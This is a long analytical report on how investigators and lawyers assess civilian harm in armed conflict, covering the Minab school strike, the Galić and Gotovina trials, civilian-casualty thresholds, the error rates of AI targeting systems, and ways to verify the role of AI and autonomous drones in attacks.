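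Later reports made the mistake look more avoidable. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators cited press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. Three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed alerts about old intelligence for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). AP adds that the Pentagon had cut back the office updating its lists of protected sites, and quotes a former official there as saying that people knew the lists were out of date.

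The official inquiry has been slow. In March the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead it, as WFMD reported, and he submitted his findings in April. CNN's Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that Central Command had held them since then. The military finished the first two stages of its routine damage assessment within a week, and these indicated US responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, but a US official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. That could plausibly explain why the review was skipped, but not why the findings stayed secret. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility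 and gave details in less than a month.

In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had reportedly told staff that it would not be released until after November 3 at the earliest. Trump has said he does not think there can be a conclusive report.

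### What lawyers made of it

Most of the legal argument concerns precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* agrees, and much of its reasoning rests on open sources. The target was a fixed building, so nobody had to decide in minutes. US forces could observe the area. The change from base to school had been visible in unclassified satellite images for about ten years. Checking a recent image of the building was therefore feasible.

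The best defence is that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that officers relied in good faith on a label from the agency responsible for such labels. The US interprets the law as allowing for reasonable, honest mistakes. A military lawyer checking the target against the same stale data would not have caught the error either. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said on March 2 that preparing this set of targets had taken months and in some cases years, so lack of time is a weak excuse. If the reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed alerts are right, it is hard to argue that American forces took the required precautions.

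Whether anyone committed a war crime is much less clear. Just Security thinks a prosecution for intentionally attacking a civilian object would fail if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, and suggests dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge. But Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers this failure so apparent that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least accepted the risk. The bypassed alerts support her argument somewhat, but they reportedly warned that data were old, not that a particular building was full of children.

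Another legal point depends on the number and timing of the missiles, which nobody has established. Just Security describes three missiles, says the school called parents after the first, and asks whether anyone reconsidered before the second and third. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school. The families Airwars quotes mostly describe calls before the first missile, and the injured teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first. If she is right, there was hardly time to reconsider, and the criticism has to be of the original plan.

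### Whether AI played a part

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March about AI's role, and they were still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on their letter. Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Former officials also blamed humans rather than AI, but they pointed to outdated, human-curated data that had gone into Maven.

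Those statements do not rule out that the software played a part. Maven may have made the outdated record look as reliable as recent ones, as Just Security suggests, though Bo says that platforms of this kind have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. It is not known whether the alerts that CNN described came from such a function. If they did, the software gave the right warning and people overrode it.

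It is not publicly known whether Maven nominated or ranked the building in Minab, whether an image classifier examined it, or whether a language model summarised anything about it. The attack is strong evidence of a failure to verify a target, but the available evidence does not show whether AI was to blame.

### Where investigators get stuck

Iran's internet traffic fell by 98 percent on the day of the strike. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or relatives and had to rely on two people who had spoken to them. AP's sources said that families feared retribution for speaking out and that all the parents had to attend the state funeral. Many of the survivors' accounts that Airwars collected first appeared in Iranian media. Those accounts may be true, but if the IRGC had been storing something in the school, a parent in Minab would hardly have been free to tell a reporter.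 Human Rights Watch found no sign that the school had been put to military use, but said it had not been able to ask about this.

Fabricated pictures can mislead people, as when Iranian outlets shared what Airwars noted appeared to be AI-generated portraits of children who did die in the strike. They also make it easier to dismiss real pictures. Trump did this in July, when he suggested that images of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". The best response is evidence from a source the suspected forger does not control. In this case, images from a commercial satellite company showed ground being prepared for new graves at the Minab cemetery from March 1 and rows of graves by March 4.

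Clear, recent satellite images can also be hard to get. Until 2020, US rules limited American companies to selling images of Israel and the Palestinian territories at a resolution no finer than about two metres, which is too coarse to show a car clearly. Early in the Gaza war, some companies delayed or restricted new images of the territory.

Deaths are even harder to count when a strike leaves no survivors. In Minab, some children survived, and relatives searched the morgue. If a bomb kills an entire household, there may be nobody to post the names, and a recorder who requires two sources will then count too few. In March 2022, an air strike destroyed the theatre in Mariupol, Ukraine, where hundreds of people were sheltering, and Russia soon controlled the ruins. Two careful investigations produced very different figures. Amnesty International could establish at least a dozen deaths, while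 the Associated Press estimated nearly 600 from witness accounts and a floor plan.

Investigators have had better access in government-held parts of Ukraine than in Iran. UN monitors have worked there since 2014, and they can interview survivors and visit craters. The type of weapon is often less useful for identifying the attacker, because both armies inherited Soviet stocks. When a Tochka-U missile killed dozens of people at Kramatorsk railway station in April 2022, Russia said that only Ukraine used that type, and investigators had to show that Russian forces had it too.

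Gaza has unusually good lists of the dead, but outsiders have poor access. Its health ministry published the names, ages and identity numbers of those killed. Airwars independently gathered some 3,000 names and found about three quarters of them on the ministry's list. Israel kept foreign journalists from entering on their own, and some incidents lack physical evidence. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, nobody produced identifiable remnants of the weapon. Human Rights Watch thought a misfired Palestinian rocket was the most likely cause and asked for a full investigation.

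Sudan is the worst documented of the four. When the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured El Fasher in October 2025, communications were largely down. Researchers at Yale University identified clusters of objects the size of human bodies in satellite images, and fighters posted videos of themselves killing people. This evidence was enough to establish that mass killing took place, and often who did it, but not to identify most of the dead.

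### What outside evidence can settle

With reasonable luck, investigators can use open sources to establish the place and time of an attack, the type of weapon and the names of many victims. They often identify the attacker too, especially when only one side has the weapon. In Minab they established all of this, and would have done so without the leaks from Washington.

It is harder to establish whether a building had a military use. A school with children in it and a football pitch outside is a fairly easy case. But if the missile had hit an apartment block where an IRGC officer rented the third floor, satellite images would not have revealed him, and frightened neighbours might not have mentioned him.

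Investigators can learn little from open sources about what an attacker knew and intended. Suppose that one officer sees an alert that the file on a building is ten years old and approves the strike anyway. Another has a fresh report, confirmed by two analysts but false, that soldiers moved into the building the night before. Both strikes leave the same crater, debris and list of victims. Open sources can show what either officer could have found out, which is why lawyers could say so much about precautions in the Minab case, but they cannot show which officer gave the order. In that case, Americans willing to talk to reporters supplied the missing information, and an investigator comparing two militaries cannot count on finding such people in the other one.

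## When civilian harm is evidence of an unlawful attack

Under humanitarian law, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker expected, and could have known, before firing. Civilian deaths alone therefore do not show a breach, and an attack that kills no civilians can still be unlawful. But deaths are evidence of a breach, and sometimes strong evidence.

### The reasonable commander

The usual test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo during the siege. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges wrote that an attack is disproportionate if someone reasonably well informed, in the attacker's position and using the information at hand sensibly,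 could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties. They applied a similar test to distinction. Nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

The tribunal's digest of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) notes that the proportionality rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated" and does not refer to the actual damage. It also cites Germany's statement, on ratifying Additional Protocol I, that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time. This protects commanders from hindsight, but it does not excuse ignorance caused by carelessness, such as never opening the file on a building.

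To apply the test, an outsider needs to know what information the attacker had or could easily have obtained, how much time there was, and which other sensors and weapons were available. They also need the attacker's estimate of civilian deaths and a rough idea of what the attack was meant to achieve. Public sources can supply some of this. For example, old satellite images showed what anyone checking the school in Minab could have seen. But attackers usually don't release their casualty estimates or what they hoped to gain.

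Galić was on trial for crimes, so prosecutors also had to prove that he acted wilfully, which covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A state can breach its duty to take precautions through ordinary negligence, without anyone committing a crime. Someone comparing two militaries is looking for breaches by states, so they need to prove less than a prosecutor does.

### What one deadly strike adds

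A made-up example shows how far a death should move an investigator who knows nothing else about a strike. Suppose that 5 percent of a force's strikes are unlawful, and that civilians die in 60 percent of the unlawful strikes and 10 percent of the lawful ones. Out of 1,000 strikes:

| | Killed civilians | Killed no civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Lawful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
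| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Civilians died in 125 strikes, of which 30 were unlawful, so a strike that killed civilians had a 24 percent probability (30/125) of being unlawful. The equivalent formula is (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10). That probability is almost five times the 5 percent for strikes overall, but about three in four of the strikes that killed civilians were still lawful. Of the 50 unlawful strikes, 20 killed no civilians, so a search that begins with civilian casualties would miss them.

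The answer depends on where the fighting takes place. In a crowded city, lawful strikes might kill civilians 30 percent of the time, and the 24 percent chance that a strike that killed civilians was unlawful would drop to about 10 percent. In a desert, where lawful strikes might kill civilians only 1 percent of the time, it would rise to 76 percent. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes 5 percent of all strikes are unlawful. In a real war that figure is a guess, and it is what the investigator is trying to find out.

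### Judging distinction from outside

Investigators can do much better by looking at the circumstances of each strike. For every sniping and shelling incident that prosecutors listed against Galić, the judges considered how far the victim was from the likely source of fire and from the front line. They also considered whether fighting or a military facility was nearby, how good the light was, and what the victim was wearing and doing. They wanted to rule out a stray bullet, fire from the other side, or a shooter who honestly mistook the victim for a combatant. The Case Matrix Network, which organises evidence for war crimes cases, likewise lists proof that there was no military object nearby and no fighting at the time.

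The ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the summary that the presiding judge read out, describes a shooting in which such details together can be evidence of an unlawful attack. On a sunny afternoon in September 1993, an eight-year-old girl called Elma and her mother went to collect some schoolbooks. The neighbourhood had been quiet that day, and there were no soldiers near them. They walked hand in hand behind a row of steel containers put there as cover from snipers. When they came out from behind it, one bullet went through the mother's thigh and into Elma's stomach, and another flew past them. Both survived. A child in daylight is hard to mistake for a soldier, and the second shot makes an accident much less likely.

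The more accurate the weapon, the more likely it is that the attacker aimed at what it hit. A guided missile that lands squarely on a clinic was probably aimed there, so the fault is likely to lie in the choice of target. A crew that hits the clinic with an unguided rocket may have been aiming at a barracks half a kilometre away. They might still have committed a different breach from targeting the clinic, because firing inaccurate rockets into a town can be indiscriminate, meaning that the attack strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction.

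The timing of a strike can suggest the attacker's intent. If a missile destroys a ministry at three in the morning, that suggests the attacker meant to destroy the building, not kill the clerks. A strike at noon suggests that the attacker either meant to kill the clerks or did not care whether they died. The noon strike may still have been lawful if the ministry was a lawful target, but the attacker has to explain why it could not wait until night.

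Galić's lawyers argued that nobody can prove a person was a civilian from age, clothes and activity alone. The judges accepted all three as relevant. They also held that a soldier who is unsure about someone must treat that person as a civilian. At trial, however, doubt favours the accused. The prosecutor must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant, so some unlawful attacks will never lead to a conviction.

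These signs are most useful when the attacker could see the victim. If an officer approves a name on a list without seeing the person, good light and a schoolgirl's clothes are little evidence of what he believed, because his belief came from a file. An outsider without that file has to look for similar cases.

### Repeated incidents

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force normally checks apartment blocks for residents before bombing them, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has quietly stopped. Its strikes on such blocks kill civilians 10 percent of the time with the checks and 60 percent of the time without them. After one deadly strike, the probability that the checks have stopped is 24 percent. It rises to 65 percent after two in a row and 92 percent after three.

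That holds only if there were no other strikes. If the three deadly strikes were among ten, and the other seven killed no civilians, the probability is about 4 percent, slightly lower than at the start. The conclusion to draw from three deadly strikes, however well documented, can depend heavily on how many strikes that killed no civilians went unreported.

The calculation also treats the strikes as independent. If one outdated map caused all three, they are closer to a single mistake made three times. In that case, it matters a great deal when somebody noticed that the map was outdated.

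The judges in Galić's case inferred from the repetition of the attacks that they were deliberate. The majority accepted 18 of the 26 listed sniping incidents and all five shelling incidents as examples of a campaign. They conceded that a fraction of the civilian casualties may have been accidents, but hundreds of civilians had died over two years, mostly in daylight and under no military pretext that the judges could find. Several witnesses also said that attacks decreased after outsiders put pressure on Galić and then increased again, which suggested that he controlled their pace. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the majority drew the "irresistible inference" that the campaign could not have happened unless the commander willed it. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison, and appeal judges raised the sentence to life in 2006.

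Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia, dissenting in part, argued that the casualty numbers were evidence against deliberate targeting. He thought a competent army deliberately targeting civilians for 23 months in a city of 340,000 people would have killed and injured many more of them, and he noted that the monthly toll had dropped significantly. The majority's finding that the aim was to terrorise people weakens his argument, because terrorising people does not require killing as many as possible. Residents had also learned to close schools, stay indoors by day and move about at night, which could explain some of the fall.

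The case of Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows how an inference from a pattern can fail. His forces shelled four towns during Operation Storm in August 1995. The trial judges treated each shell that landed more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as evidence of an unlawful attack, and sentenced him to 24 years. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), all five appeal judges agreed that no trial evidence suggested a 200-metre margin of error. They acquitted him by three votes to two.

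The details of the Gotovina case matter to anyone who wants to use errors as evidence of an unlawful attack. *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, by Voudouri, reproduces the main passages for a Red Cross casebook. One expert based his estimates on a gun firing from 14.5 kilometres, but the Croatian guns whose distance the trial judges had established were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther away than that. Another witness thought 400 metres was an acceptable error for a first shot. By Gotovina's count, that figure would have left only 13 impacts unexplained. Prosecutors replied that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any known target. The majority answered that, in the town of Knin at least, the gunners might have been aiming at passing military vehicles. Judge Carmel Agius, dissenting, asked how an army accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by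 hundreds of metres. That is a good question, although one hit on a car may have been luck.

An outsider who argues from a list of people that software misidentified likewise needs to know how often the software makes such mistakes where the military used it, not in a laboratory or another country. A comparison of two militaries does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it should show readers where the assumed error rate came from.

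### Why proportionality is harder

An outsider can often estimate roughly how many civilian deaths a careful planner would have expected from the size of the warhead, the number of flats in the building and the hour of the attack. But a proportionality judgement also depends on the military advantage the attacker expected, and outsiders can see almost no evidence of that.

Imagine that an attacker intercepts an order for an armoured brigade to cross a small country bridge the next morning. Its aircraft destroys the bridge and kills twelve people on a bus. With the bridge gone, the brigade takes another road, so outsiders never see the tanks that would have been the best evidence of the attack's purpose. Reporters find no troops within thirty kilometres, and the bridge seems to have had little military value. Another attacker could invent such an intercept afterwards, and the reporters could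 not tell the two cases apart.

The military value of an individual is just as hard to estimate. A man described as a "commander" may have been planning an attack for the next day or running a motor pool. His importance also depends on who could replace him and what else the attacker was doing that week.

Even judges who can summon witnesses struggle to decide whether an attack was disproportionate. In the Gotovina case, the trial judges found it disproportionate to shell places in Knin where Milan Martić, the Croatian Serb leader and a lawful target, might have been. The majority on appeal gave this finding little weight because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any findings on the resulting damage or casualties.

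Outsiders can sometimes judge extreme cases. The Galić trial covered the shelling of a crowd of about 200 people at a football match in a Sarajevo suburb. Half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attacker must have expected excessive harm to civilians. They also held that an apparently disproportionate attack may support the inference that civilians were the real target.

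For cases in between, an investigator can ask how valuable the target would have had to be to justify the expected civilian harm. If a strike on a rented room was likely to kill forty people, the attacker would need to show that the man in the room was exceptionally important. Failing to show this does not prove a breach, but the attacker would have to disclose that evidence for anyone else to believe that there was none.

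### Preset limits on expected deaths

Some militaries set in advance the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must refer a strike to someone more senior. In American usage, this number is called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The threshold saves time because staff can approve routine strikes without consulting a general, and it sends the strikes expected to kill the most civilians to people who should have a wider view.

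The best-known recent figures concern Israel. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that the military had severely weakened its safeguards after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An order that day let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The order covered thousands of junior fighters and minor sites that earlier campaigns had not focused on. For some senior Hamas leaders, the military authorised strikes that could kill more than 100 civilians, according to Common Dreams (2012). Common Dreams also relayed an October 8 order that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total.

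Many outlets carried these numbers, but they were repeating one investigation and so do not confirm it. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the investigation's journalists interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its methods had consistently been lawful. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct 7 fueling high death toll*. The military has therefore confirmed the change of rules, but the specific numbers rest on the newspaper's reporting. +972 had earlier published leaked accounts of similar limits, also from unnamed officers.

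Casualty records are consistent with the reported limits but don't prove them. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes a count, used in the investigation, of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. We would expect high tolls under a high limit, but bad estimates could also cause them. A Reuters report carried by Nukta says the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. If the model regularly predicted eight deaths in strikes that killed twenty people, officers could have kept predicted deaths within their limit while actual deaths exceeded it. The New York Times also found that the military routinely failed to carry out post-strike reviews of civilian harm, which might have revealed such an error.

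The American figures come from named officers. Citing a briefing by the general who had run the air war in Iraq, the New York Times reported in July 2003 that strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. Peter Gersten, a general who helped to run the later campaign against Islamic State, said in a 2021 interview that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Both generals were recalling campaigns they had helped to run, and their accounts do not establish what limits American forces use now.

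Ranking the two militaries by these numbers alone would be a mistake, because a limit of 20 that a mid-ranking officer can approve is a different safeguard from a limit of 30 that requires a cabinet member's approval. Rumsfeld's record suggests, though, that senior approval may not stop many attacks.

Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected harm against the advantage of a particular attack, so a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths is not the legal test. Under a limit of 20, a strike expected to kill five civilians is within the rules of engagement, but it is probably excessive if the target is a cook who occasionally carries a rifle. A strike above the limit might be lawful if it would stop an imminent attack on a city. Staying below the limit also does not excuse a planner from waiting an hour for the target to leave a crowded building.

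A limit on expected civilian deaths can still be useful evidence. If officers approved every strike below a limit of 20 without asking who the target was, they did not weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage. A document or credible witness showing this would reveal a fault in the whole procedure. A low limit is weaker evidence of good conduct, because a force can set its limit at zero and then wrongly record every man in a building as a fighter.

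### Known error rates

The hardest question for software that nominates people as targets is whether a military may keep using a system it knows will sometimes pick out civilians. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that an early precaution is to measure how often this happens. Without that number, nobody can say whether a further check is justified. Wolf adds that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate is extremely high and the human operators do not correct it.

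At lower rates, he says, the answer depends on what is feasible. Militaries may weigh the drawbacks of a precaution, such as delay, extra staff and missed real targets, against the civilian lives it would save. If two in ten of the people a system nominates are civilians, a fix that halves the errors spares 100 civilians for every 1,000 nominations, but if the rate is one in a hundred, the same fix spares five. The same delay might be clearly worthwhile in the first case and arguable in the second.

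On this view, knowing about an error and leaving it uncorrected can itself be a failure of precautions, even if no single attack looks unreasonable. Wolf reasons that the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting, including the choice of system and of the features it uses to recognise a fighter. Otherwise a commander could take care over which groups are lawful targets and then undo that work by identifying their members carelessly.

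The opposing view is that the law has always accepted reasonable error. Soldiers misread uniforms, and pilots bomb the wrong factory. Every method of choosing targets has some error rate, so if knowing the rate made a method unlawful, nobody could lawfully fight. Such a rule would also give militaries a reason not to measure their mistakes. The last point is the strongest, but the Galić test largely meets it, because a force that could measure its errors and declines to do so is hardly making reasonable use of the information available.

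A single accuracy figure for a system is of very little use unless one knows where the military used it, because the share of wrong names on its list depends on how many fighters live there. In an imaginary city of 500,000 adults, 10,000 of them fighters, a classifier that correctly flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians would list 9,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so 35 percent of the names would be wrong. In a city of the same size with only 500 fighters, the same software would produce a list that was 92 percent civilian.

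If officers then check each name and remove half of the civilians but no fighters, about 21 percent of the remaining names in the first city belong to civilians. Checking only that the target is a man, as officers reportedly described doing with Lavender, would miss every civilian man on the list.

The classifier is difficult to defend if its errors had an easy remedy. Each officer may have had a reasonable basis for each decision, and analysts working by hand might have made more mistakes. Wolf himself sees no inherent reason why software should produce more false identifications than people do. But suppose a stricter setting would have cut the civilians flagged to 980 and the fighters flagged to 7,000. The military would have lost 2,000 targets and taken 3,920 civilians off its list. It is hard to see how a commander who knew those figures could keep the looser setting and claim to have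 done everything feasible. That claim would be much stronger if every available change would have lost nearly all the fighters and spared only a handful of civilians. Any breach lies in refusing a feasible correction, and the error rate helps to show the consequences of that refusal.

Some errors cannot be foreseen. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines drones that kill several civilians because a pattern in local clothing confuses the software when seen from a certain angle. Testers had tried typical local dress and found no problem. Kwik accepts that the first deaths would be a genuine accident, but he criticizes the similar incidents that several platoons using the drones in the same region go on to report. He argues that the spirit of humanitarian law requires militaries to take all feasible steps to prevent a recurrence once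 they can know of the risk, though he presents his detailed scheme for doing so as best practice, not settled law.

Outsiders can make a military aware of civilian harm by reporting it. Formal complaints about attacks on civilians reached Galić during the siege, and the judges relied on them in finding that he knew what his troops were doing. Suppose a defence ministry's aircraft bomb three bakeries, mistaking them for weapons stores. A human rights group sends the ministry the coordinates, and the next month the aircraft bomb a fourth bakery. The ministry can no longer say that such a mistake was unforeseeable. It can still say that the fourth strike had a different cause, and its own records may be the only way to check.

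## Establishing what part AI played

A defence ministry accused of repeating a software error can reply that software had nothing to do with the attack. A ministry can also boast that AI made a campaign more precise. Checking either claim requires finding out what AI did, which involves three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether AI was present, meaning that the force had it and was using it at the time. The second is whether it contributed to the attack, meaning that its output changed what a person or a weapon did. The third is whether the harm would have occurred without it.

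Suppose an air force bombs a farmhouse and kills a family of six. A published contract shows that the headquarters behind the strike uses software to recommend targets, so AI was probably in use there, but the contract doesn't show what part it played in this strike. The software may have put the farmhouse at the top of its list, and an officer who had never heard of the place approved it. Or an informer may have phoned in the coordinates while the software was analysing another valley. Or the officer may have already decided to strike on the informer's word when the software also listed the farmhouse, and taken the listing as a reason not to look again. In this last case AI contributed a little, but the family would probably have died without it.

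Outsiders hardly ever have direct evidence of what would have happened without AI. In the case of Minab, they can show only that American forces were using AI in the campaign.

### Statements, leaks and purchases

Official statements are the easiest evidence to get, but they usually concern a whole campaign. The Pentagon AI chief's remark about 13,000 targets in Iran established that AI was used, but not what it did for any one of them. Human Rights Watch notes that senior officials attribute much of that campaign's tempo to AI. The British army said that ASGARD, a prototype it tried out in Estonia in 2025, cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. Officials who make such claims are often defending a budget or trying to impress an enemy. After a disastrous strike, they may prefer to blame a person or a machine, depending on whose job is at risk. An admission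 that goes against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight.

Leaks are the public evidence most likely to show whether AI contributed, because an officer who sat at the screen can describe what it showed and what he did next. But he saw only what happened at his own desk during his own shifts. He may be shifting blame onto the software, and he seldom knows the names of the people who died. Several officers from the same office may be repeating the same rumour. A leaked document is better evidence if someone can authenticate it.

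GIJN's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* advises reporters to trace harm back through procurement, cloud contracts and software updates. These records can show who supplied a system, what it was meant to do and roughly when it arrived. They show much less about whether or how it was used, since ministries buy software that never works, and an update can change a system without a new contract. Shabibi reports that the US military fielded many AI systems years before the public knew, so the lack of a contract from 2018 is poor evidence that a unit had no AI that year. Shabibi also warns that much of the digital record of current wars, such as deleted WhatsApp messages, may never reach historians.

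### What a supplier can see

Suppliers have records that the public does not, and often stay involved after the sale. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their makers during use. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how much a supplier can learn from its own records.

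In May of that year, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm, drawing on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did in clouds run by other companies. It also said that militaries typically use their own software, or a defence contractor's, for such operations. The review therefore did not cover the places where targeting software was most likely to be running.

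In August, The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 was storing vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft brought in the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on September 25 that nobody had opened the Israeli defense ministry's content and that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported elements of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off the subscriptions involved.

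A supplier can therefore find useful evidence without reading a customer's files. Billing records show how much storage and computing a customer used and which services it paid for, but not what the data contained. The Guardian learned that from its sources, and Smith acknowledged that some of them had information his company could not get. The sources' precise allegations probably also helped the reviewers decide where to look, which is a reason to be wary when a supplier says it has found nothing.

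Some accounts of the review overstated its findings. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reported that Microsoft had "determined" that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, but Smith said only that there was evidence for parts of the story. The review also does not connect any recorded phone call to an air strike. A customer can also move to another provider. In Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, sources said the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon's cloud, and it appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the story.

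### Strike tempo

A large military could run a very fast campaign without AI, though people often take speed as a sign of it. US forces hit about 340 targets a day in Iran. If preparing one target by hand took ten hours of staff time (an invented figure), that pace would require 3,400 hours of work a day, or about 285 people on twelve-hour shifts. The American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 people. The pace would be easier still to reach without AI if the military had spent years preparing a target list, as the Pentagon says it had for the opening strikes on Iran.

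The pace of strikes is better evidence of automation later in a war, once a force has run through the targets it listed beforehand. If a force with a small staff is still hitting hundreds of new targets a day in the fifth week, it is probably using some kind of automation. But the pace doesn't show which targets the software found.

### Kallenborn's case for checking after use

Individual weapons offer more to examine. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that inspectors should look for autonomous weapons during and after use instead of in factories. Traditional arms control depends on specialised material and equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but autonomy is mostly software. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire on their own, and on some weapons autonomy may be only a setting. Armies do, however, lose huge numbers of drones,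 and inspectors can examine the ones that come down. Kallenborn accepts that this will not deter all use, but he hopes the prospect of detection and punishment will discourage the worst uses.

This method checks weapons only after people have died, but most evidence of compliance with humanitarian law also comes that late, and factory inspections would miss a later change of settings. A more serious limitation is that the method works only for AI inside weapons. When software recommends a house as a target and a pilot bombs it, the software is on a computer hundreds of kilometres away and leaves no trace in the rubble.

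Reaction speed is one of the signs Kallenborn discusses, and suitable sensors may record a weapon responding faster than any person could. But speed shows only that a weapon is automatic, which is a much broader category than AI. Automatic guns have fired at incoming missiles for decades, and Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, dives onto radar emissions without any machine learning. Speed also doesn't show that the machine chose the target, since a drone may make very quick corrections after its operator has picked one.

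Swarms raise a similar difficulty. Nobody can steer hundreds of drones by hand at once, but the drones may all be following routes that someone programmed beforehand. Kallenborn suggests checking whether they respond to events, for instance whether one drone turns to attack the target of another that has been shot down. Observers would still have to rule out a person controlling the drones by radio. In *Very difficult to defeat*, Moroziuk (2026) describes Russian long-range drones that use cameras and mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, to strike Kyiv precisely. An observer who assumed that no operator could control a drone so far from Russian lines might wrongly credit its accuracy to AI.

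Wreckage can hold flight logs, images and video, and specialists can trace the components. Investigators learn more from the absence of an AI processor than from its presence. Suppose they collect 1,000 drones, of which 200 can choose their own targets and 800 need an operator. Of the 200, 196 carry an AI processor. So do 400 of the others, because the same processor helps a drone to navigate or to follow a target its operator has marked. Among the 596 drones with the processor, 33 percent can choose their own targets, compared with 20 percent of the whole collection. Among the 404 without it, only 1 percent can.

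That assumes autonomy needs the chip. Ordinary processors can run simple recognition software, and the Harpy does not need to recognise images. Investigators also have to be sure that the explosion did not destroy the chip and that nobody removed it.

Kallenborn regards the lack of any means of receiving instructions as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. But a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either, and a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable has no antenna, though its wreckage should include a spool. The best evidence is code that lists the kinds of object to attack. But military drones may encrypt that code or destroy themselves, and experts know their insides less well than those of commercial drones.

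Intercepted communications can provide evidence of AI's role that the hardware cannot. A state might overhear a commander ordering a crew to let its drones choose their own targets, or an analyst saying that a name came from "the system", though that might mean a spreadsheet rather than AI. The state that made the recording also chooses which part to release, and it will rarely let outsiders hear the rest.

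### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, many news outlets reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt down people on its own. Their source was the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which said that retreating fighters and convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" the previous year by larger uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but it did not identify a particular attack that they carried out that way.

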